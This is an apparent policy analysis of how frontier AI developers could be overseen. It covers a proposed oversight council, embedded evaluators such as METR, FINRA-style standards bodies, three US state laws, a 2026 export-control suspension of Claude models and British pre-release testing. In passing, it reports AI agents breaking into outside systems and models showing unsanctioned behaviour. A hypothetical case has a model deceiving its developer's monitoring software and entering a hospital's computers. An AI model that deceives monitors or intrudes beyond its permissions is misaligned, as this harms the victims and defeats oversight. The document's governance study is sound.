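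Anthropic would accept these powers in a contract with binding arbitration. For urgent disputes, some arbitration institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator who rules within about two weeks. Large customers could also promise not to buy a model released against the council's decision. This promise would be harder to keep than the clothing brands' similar one, because the brands could choose among more than a thousand factories, while a bank that gave up Claude would have only a few other frontier developers to choose from. The promise would put pressure on Anthropic only if many customers made it, and it would not affect a model that Anthropic used only internally.

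The council also needs a rule for a vote of six to six. Opponents of a release would need seven votes to stop it if a tie let it go ahead, but only six if a tie blocked it. The chair could cast the deciding vote within a week and publish the reasons, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. Unlike the ILO's representative, the chair would not be allowed to abstain.

The council should not wait by default when a model is already causing harm, so any four members could order a 72-hour pause, which would end unless a majority extended it. To guard against misuse, the council would have to publish each order and limit how often the same members could repeat it.

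Anthropic should not choose the chair alone, because the chair could decide the closest votes. AI has no equivalent of the ILO, which has long experience of bringing employers and unions together. If the company and the council could not agree on a chair, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could appoint one. The secretary-general had a similar role in appointing arbitrators under the Accord.

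Anthropic could pay for the council by a fixed formula, as the brands did for the Accord. The formula might be based on Anthropic's spending on computing. Anthropic would pay several years in advance into a trust like Meta's. To keep Anthropic from having the power over renewals that Meta has, the contract would require new payments before the money ran low.

### Expertise, absent victims and secrets

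Most people on such a council would know little about training a model. The Accord's committee members did not have to be structural engineers because they hired engineers, who could check a staircase against a building code. Frontier models have no such code. Council members can reasonably decide how much risk the public should bear, but they would depend on the safety officer to tell them how large the risk was. A check by a second expert and standards from an expert-led body would reduce that dependence but not eliminate it.

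People who do not know they are at risk are harder to represent. Many Bangladeshi workers had no union at their factory, but the Accord's unions knew which buildings those workers were in. Nobody could have listed in advance the organisations that OpenAI's agents would break into. A lottery can include people who belong to no organised group, and a complaints office could hear from anyone whose computers a model had entered. But people chosen by lot have no voters to satisfy, so the panels could meet every year to question the members they had elected and replace any who had done badly.

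Developers would also worry about leaks. The Accord's inspectors published the defects at each factory but kept confidential which brands bought from it. An AI council could publish a list of overdue safety fixes without describing how to exploit the weaknesses. Only the safety officer's engineers would see the most sensitive records, and council members would get written findings.

With 12 members and 100 engineers, the council would be about 2 per cent as large as Anthropic's workforce, though many of the company's employees probably have no access to its most sensitive files. The council would add a small risk of a leak. Keeping details from the members would reduce that risk, but would make it harder for them to notice if the safety officer had missed something or grown too close to the company.

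## Industry-funded bodies and evaluators inside the company

In 2026 several frontier developers proposed oversight by evaluators that the industry would fund or that a company would invite into its own offices. This would be quicker to arrange than a council that could delay a developer's models, which no frontier developer has agreed to. By December, some of these evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

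### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a private American body to test the most capable models before release. Developers would fund it and the US government would back it, according to TechCentral. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, and the rest would go to industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for models that deceive people or act on their own.

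Hassabis proposed that developers at first choose whether to submit a model for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, he wanted every frontier model to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, wherever the developer was based.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, doubted that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He pointed out that international banking and anti-money-laundering standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

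### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his oversight body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. A 1938 law let brokers regulate themselves under government supervision, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Firms that trade securities for the American public generally have to join. Members pay fees that depend partly on their revenue and staff numbers, and people from outside the industry outnumber insiders on the board.

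FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can demand records and testimony from them. If it finds misconduct, it can send a warning letter, impose a fine, suspend a firm or bar a broker from the industry. A firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. It can cancel or reduce a FINRA penalty on appeal but cannot increase it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not use so much government power on its own. An AI standards body that failed a model might also have to wait for officials to confirm the result.

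FINRA uses its power to stop brokers from working, suspending or barring hundreds a year. But it missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Allen Stanford's brokerage in Texas sold certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua, in a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board later found that the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff had doubted whether a foreign bank's certificates fell under its authority. Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no power to examine. The SEC could examine that business but also missed the fraud.

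In both cases, the dangerous part of the business was just outside FINRA's jurisdiction. Hassabis's body would have a similar gap if it reviewed only models that developers planned to release, because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was not one of them.

FINRA also has so many members that it can offend any one of them without risking much of its funding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier developers. If they shared the cost of an oversight body equally, it would lose a fifth of its budget if one left. The institute suggests that a government-run assessment of so few companies could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

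### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September, Amodei called on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

Six people from METR, which had helped review the Hugging Face attack, began working at Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

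Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also test models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so it has some interest in Claude's reputation.

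METR had already begun a separate review of Anthropic, which gives an idea of what an invited evaluator can achieve. It interviewed staff and studied internal data over about 11 weeks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

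METR was willing to contradict its host in public, but outsiders cannot easily check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fear is reasonable, but the same details would also embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. A second evaluator with the same access could settle whether the redactions were justified.

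The 11 weeks are also a reason to worry about Hassabis's plan, which allows at most 30 days. The body he proposes would answer narrower questions, but it would have little time to investigate a surprising result.

In September, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. The November reports weaken the charge that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but they don't address the point about authority. METR published them two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors were still eager to buy. Some may have seen faster progress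 as good news.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
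- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

These projects are useful but much narrower than watching a whole company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must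 tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such arrangements yet and that it expects to deepen them.

These limits matter because one OpenAI team did not get what it had seen before the Hugging Face attack to the leaders who needed to know. An assessor who could read staff messages might have passed it on. In *send them in*, Leicht argues that outsiders should have such access permanently, because the dangerous decision may be how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test.

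In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had reason to look cooperative that week because, according to ITPro, California's attorney general had just sued the company, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents.

### A pledge and two bills

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's assessors may well satisfy it, so a few short projects are apparently enough to keep this promise.

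Two California bills would give private evaluators some legal standing. SB 813, as its sponsor first drafted it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither approach would require a developer to hire an evaluator, whereas Illinois has made audits compulsory.

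| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled; most board members would be independent | Developers | Models shortly before release | Nothing at first; later, a release in the United States |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Most internal systems | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Donors for METR; unclear for the others | Material for each agreed project | Nothing |
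| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Safety controls | Nothing |
| Private body under SB 813 | The developer, from bodies approved by the state | Presumably the developer | What certification requires | Its certificate, but not the release |
| Auditor under AB 1405 | The company, from a state register | Presumably the company | What the audit requires | Nothing |

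### Competition between checkers

SB 813 resembles a proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill. The proposal would let the government authorise several private bodies. A developer could choose one, show that it met a heightened standard of care, and receive protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models.

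He mainly argues that nobody yet knows how best to check a frontier developer, and that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to find out. Private bodies could try different tests and technical standards and compete on cost. If one method failed, the whole country would not be stuck with it.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) had proposed a stricter version, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Ball's scheme would let a developer opt out and accept the risk of being sued.

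When companies choose their own evaluator, they have a reason to choose the laxest, and evaluators that want customers have a reason to relax their standards. This seems to have happened with credit ratings, where companies that sell bonds pay the agencies that rate them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as competition from Fitch grew in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated, those two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

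Ball includes safeguards against such a race. The most obvious is that the government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation, and the body could then no longer offer its customers protection from lawsuits. But officials would have to discover the laxity before it led to a disaster, so they would need to repeat some of the tests themselves. And with only about five frontier developers, a private body might have just one or two as customers. It would struggle to refuse a certificate to a company that provided half its income.

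### What an embedded evaluator lacks

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that he copies the supervisors' presence on site but omits three things that make them effective. The bank does not decide whether to pay them, they can escalate through known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an evaluator without these three things is an auditor.

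This is a little unfair to METR. Its staff at Anthropic can notice a problem during training and tell a manager the same day, whereas an ordinary auditor would arrive months later. But if the manager ignored them, the METR staff could only take the matter to someone else at Anthropic or publish it.

Who funds an overseer matters less than whether the company can get rid of it. FINRA does better on this test even though the industry pays for it. A brokerage that stopped paying would have to leave the business, and it knows that a warning can lead to a suspension. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic can still end its access.

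Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a pooled fund, from which an independent body would pay the supervisors. The supervisors would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop three listed actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the developer could appeal quickly.

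A randomised trial in India offers some support for the fund. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, where each factory normally hired and paid its own environmental auditor. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so the pool may explain only part of the improvement. Measuring a chimney's smoke a second time is also much easier than confirming that a model is safe.

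The cost should not be an obstacle. A hundred supervisors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million for each of five developers. Anthropic's spending commitments for a single year are thousands of times larger.

The proposal for an independent body needs more work. In the outline by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the body has five to seven members, does not inspect models and takes no more than 20 per cent of its money from any contributor. Yet it would have to decide whether to extend a stop that might cost a developer billions of dollars, which it could hardly do without its own engineers. The limit on contributions would require at least five contributors, so if only Anthropic and OpenAI joined, the body would have to find other funders, such as pension funds.

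Supervisors may also be reluctant to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act.

### One contract for every country

FINRA's authority over an international bank is largely limited to the bank's American brokerage. A contract with Anthropic could cover its offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich as well as the computing it leases in Norway. Like a loan covenant, the contract would not need a treaty. It would let supervisors question staff in all these places and read the records of training runs.

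Anthropic would have to extend the contract to businesses it does not own. The four break-ins by Claude models began in an outside firm's test environment, so a contract that covered only Anthropic's own systems might not have applied to them. The company could require each testing firm and data centre operator to admit the supervisors, as the clothing brands did with their suppliers in Bangladesh.

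Local law would still limit what the supervisors could do. European privacy law, for example, restricts how an employer may share its employees' messages. Rivals who agree to delay their products may also be breaking competition law. Ball warns that developers could get into legal trouble merely by sharing safety information directly with each other, and suggests that a third party handle it. A statute could exempt safety stops from competition law, but the developers cannot create that exemption themselves.

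Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer could also leave if a stop threatened years of work. It could withdraw from the contract, reorganise, or move the work somewhere the contract did not apply. They want the contract to specify the consequences of leaving, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers. A large deposit would help, but it might not be enough if obeying a stop would lose the developer more money. If leaving cost a developer a $1 billion deposit and obeying a stop cost it $3 billion in sales, it would still save $2 billion by leaving.

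Some developers would never sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the binding stops until enough companies had joined, so that the first to join would not fall behind its rivals, but one important company could then hold up the whole scheme by refusing. According to TechCentral, Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit their models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, even if a contract requires it to. Hassabis's plan also gives African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reach their markets.

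Contracts are therefore a good way to give one checker access to a company in many countries, but they work poorly if the company is unwilling. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need legislation, and so does Anthropic. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law on embedded evaluators.

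A single government can sometimes restrict a developer's operations more widely than any contract could. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put two new Claude models under export controls, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

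## Separate regulators: the American states, Washington and London

One department of the American government imposed the export controls that took two Claude models offline in June 2026. By then California had a law on frontier developers, New York had passed one and Illinois was about to. British officials had helped to test one of the models before its launch. Each authority acted under its own rules, and nobody was responsible for coordinating them.

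### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to require annual outside audits.

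The three laws cover the same companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so the extra training that produced OpenAI's o1 would count. The bill has no explicit rule on computing used to make synthetic data.

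Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a threshold based on spending instead. Under the revenue test, a company that had spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from most of these duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This gives officials some of the early warning that Wills hopes to get from supervision. But the developer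 writes the summary, and none of the three laws gives officials a right to sit in on meetings, test a model or halt a release.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
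| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours, counted as in New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
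| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Lawyers disagree about how different the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as harmonised enough to form a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard, partly because its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. Both views are reasonable. The publishing duties are almost word for word the same, so one framework should work for all three states, but a developer must still track different offices and deadlines.

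Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's other publishing duties. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which was part of the problem with the factory auditors in Gujarat. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets the developer redact the report before sending it to the state, so the auditor may know more about the developer than the officials who enforce the law.

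The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a private company to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, but a publicly traded company has to name only owners of at least half. Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will not have to name Amazon or Google in its filing, as it would have if it were still private, although in this case their stakes are already public.

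The penalties are small for companies of this size, and bad publicity would probably worry Anthropic more. Its spending commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $194 million a day, so the highest penalty of $3 million equals about 22 minutes of spending.

### An incident on 1 March 2027

California, New York and Illinois accept only federal rules as substitutes for their own, so complying with one state's law never counts as complying with another's. California may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York may do the same, but *Section 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. No existing federal rule seems to meet these conditions.

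Suppose that at 09:00 in San Francisco on Monday 1 March 2027, Anthropic discovers that a model it uses for programming has been deceiving the company's monitoring software. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour, and the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic already knows enough for every reporting deadline to start running. In the ordinary case, nobody is in immediate danger, while in the urgent case the model has also got into a hospital's computers and patients could die.

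| Recipient | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority | No report due | 09:00 in San Francisco, Tuesday 2 March |
| New York's office | Noon in New York, Thursday 4 March | The same |
| Illinois's agency and attorney general | 11:00 in Chicago, Thursday 4 March | The same |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | The same |

The Thursday deadlines all fall at 09:00 San Francisco time. In the urgent case, a lawyer might argue that the 24-hour report replaces the ordinary report in California and New York, because the ordinary deadline there is "subject to" the urgent rule. Anthropic would be safer filing both reports.

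The duplication in this example is a minor nuisance. The states ask for nearly the same facts (the date, why the incident qualifies and a short description of what happened), so an employee could write one page and send it to four offices.

None of the laws specifies who should receive the urgent report, so the developer has to decide which authority is appropriate while the model is still inside the hospital's computers. A warning can easily go to the wrong place, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did. A single telephone number for all three states would be a cheap improvement.

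More seriously, the laws might not have covered the break-ins of 2026 at all. All three use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and most of it requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if somebody dies or is physically hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Medicare break-in looks even less likely to qualify.

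Victims abroad would get little help from these laws even if an incident qualified, because the developer does not have to tell them about it and the reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. California and Illinois authorise their officials to pass reports to the federal government and certain state bodies, but not expressly to a foreign government. New York's office may, but does not have to, share them with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's.

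Another gap is that any frontier developer must report a critical incident, whatever its revenue, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### Washington: tests, orders and bills

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangers to national security, such as the ability to hack. Developers take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to such testing in 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI cannot demand a model or delay a release, so its findings matter only if the developer or another part of the government acts on them.

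Meanwhile, a White House executive order in late 2025 set out to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The president cannot repeal a state law this way, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a law such as SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and no general federal statute covers frontier safety. The threat to funding may work better against a state where many rural homes still lack broadband.

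SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency could try to use contract terms to keep some information from California.

Congress could displace the state laws directly, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Neither chamber is known to have passed it. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he complained that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Pritzker is a Democrat criticising a Republican government, but he was right that Congress had not passed a similar law.

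The replacement Congress chose for the state laws would matter more than whether it displaced them. A federal law with one reporting office, a short deadline and audits could improve on all three state laws, but one that only cancelled them would leave voluntary tests and promises such as the White House accord.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government stopped a model without a new AI law. Its action against Anthropic came ten days after an executive order of 2 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, but the Commerce Department used export controls, a much older kind of power.

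The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

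American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco as an export to that person's country. To obey the order selectively, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which most online services never ask for. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

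The decision belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, which can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks, or ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

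Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, so a regulator should have had someone without those interests check Amazon's warning, even if it was sincere. The National Security Agency's involvement suggests that this may have happened.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not judge between the two sides because the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair statutory process.

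Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards first, so the suspension may have made the models somewhat safer. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

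A company in Lyon that had built its customer service on Fable 5 could do little during those weeks except switch to an older Claude model, which the order did not affect, or to another developer. It might have had a claim against Anthropic under its contract, but it had almost no way to challenge the order, because the 2018 statute behind most American export controls exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Its best hope was probably that its own government would complain. The European Commission did warn that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian account of a Financial Times report published by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. There is no sign that the complaints shortened the suspension.

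So the Commerce Department had the strongest stop authority of any overseer discussed so far, and could use it within hours. It answered mainly to the president and hardly at all to the foreign users the order targeted.

### Britain's tests by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but no power to compel anyone, so developers decide whether to let it test a model before release. The British government set it up in 2023 to study what advanced models can do and how to make them safer. Taxpayers pay for it, and it answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

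Anthropic cooperated with the institute for a long time. The institute was among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. It later published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. As worded, the June order would have barred the institute's British staff from both models, just after they had helped test Fable 5.

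*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute. Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, although similar American organisations had received access. Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked for the exclusion, but nobody confirmed it and Anthropic declined to comment. The company had said earlier that it was working with the American government to give more partners access, both in the United States and abroad.

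OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so American developers had not all withdrawn from British testing at the same time. Then Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that both companies might withhold their next models from the institute. The White House had reportedly asked developers to hold models back until the United States had tested them. If that is right, Britain was losing early access because of another government's decision, and complaining to Anthropic would achieve little.

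Parliament could require developers to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain. This would give the institute real power over a reluctant developer, but it would not help if Washington forbade the developer to show the model to foreigners. Anthropic could then obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain, and it would probably do so because its headquarters are in San Francisco. British companies would lose access to the model, and British officials would still not know how dangerous it was.

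### One office or several

Extra regulators do more good by testing models than by holding vetoes over their release. Suppose three regulators each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing a serious danger in a new model, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them will notice the danger 97 per cent of the time. But if each can also block a release, and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, a developer that needs approval from all three will have a safe release blocked about 14 per cent of the time.

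If the regulators all rely on the same summary written by Anthropic, their mistakes will not be independent, because anything missing from it will mislead all of them. The British institute's own tests are therefore more useful than a fourth state office receiving the same one-page report. Additional reviews also add delay if governments insist on going in turn. Three 30-day tests would delay a model by 90 days, or by 30 if the governments ran them at the same time.

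Several regulators are also harder to capture than one. A developer that had won over the White House would still have to deal with the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, who are directly elected and enforce the state laws. In New York and Illinois, injured people cannot sue under these laws, so they have little protection if the attorney general loses interest. Still, Illinois voters can replace their attorney general without waiting for a presidential election.

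The states have learned from one another, which they could not have done under a single national regulator, but the rules have not always become stricter as a result. New York shortened California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois kept the shorter deadline and added audits. But New York's original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million and moved closer to California's law in other ways.

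The states are weaker on expertise. California's reports go to an office that mostly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. New York's financial regulator is better placed, because it already supervises banks and requires them to report serious hacks within 72 hours. But each office needs people who can tell when a developer's explanation makes no sense, and those people can earn far more working for the developer. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, which pays for staff but doesn't make qualified staff easier to find. The three states could share one technical team and still leave each attorney general free to sue.

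Developers sometimes threaten to move when a state regulates them. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Texas, it would still be subject to New York's law, because the law covers any frontier model that a developer trains, offers or runs even partly in New York. To avoid the law, the company would have to withdraw its models from the state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so withdrawing from all three would be very expensive. A threat to build the next data centre elsewhere is more believable and may sway a governor who wants the jobs.

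Small jurisdictions have much less bargaining power. If New Zealand alone demanded a month of tests before every release, a developer could skip the country and lose few sales. Skipping would be much harder if New Zealand and two dozen other countries made the same demand together.

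## One regulator for many countries: the European Union

The European Union can make such a demand on behalf of 27 countries and about 450 million people. It has two systems for supervising companies that operate in all of those countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic have to deal with both. For personal data, the authority of one member state takes the lead and the others can object. For the most capable AI models, a single office in Brussels acts for the whole Union.

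### The lead-authority rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal information in the EU since May 2018. Every member state has at least one independent authority to enforce it. If the authorities all acted separately, a company with users across the Union could face more than two dozen investigations of the same conduct.

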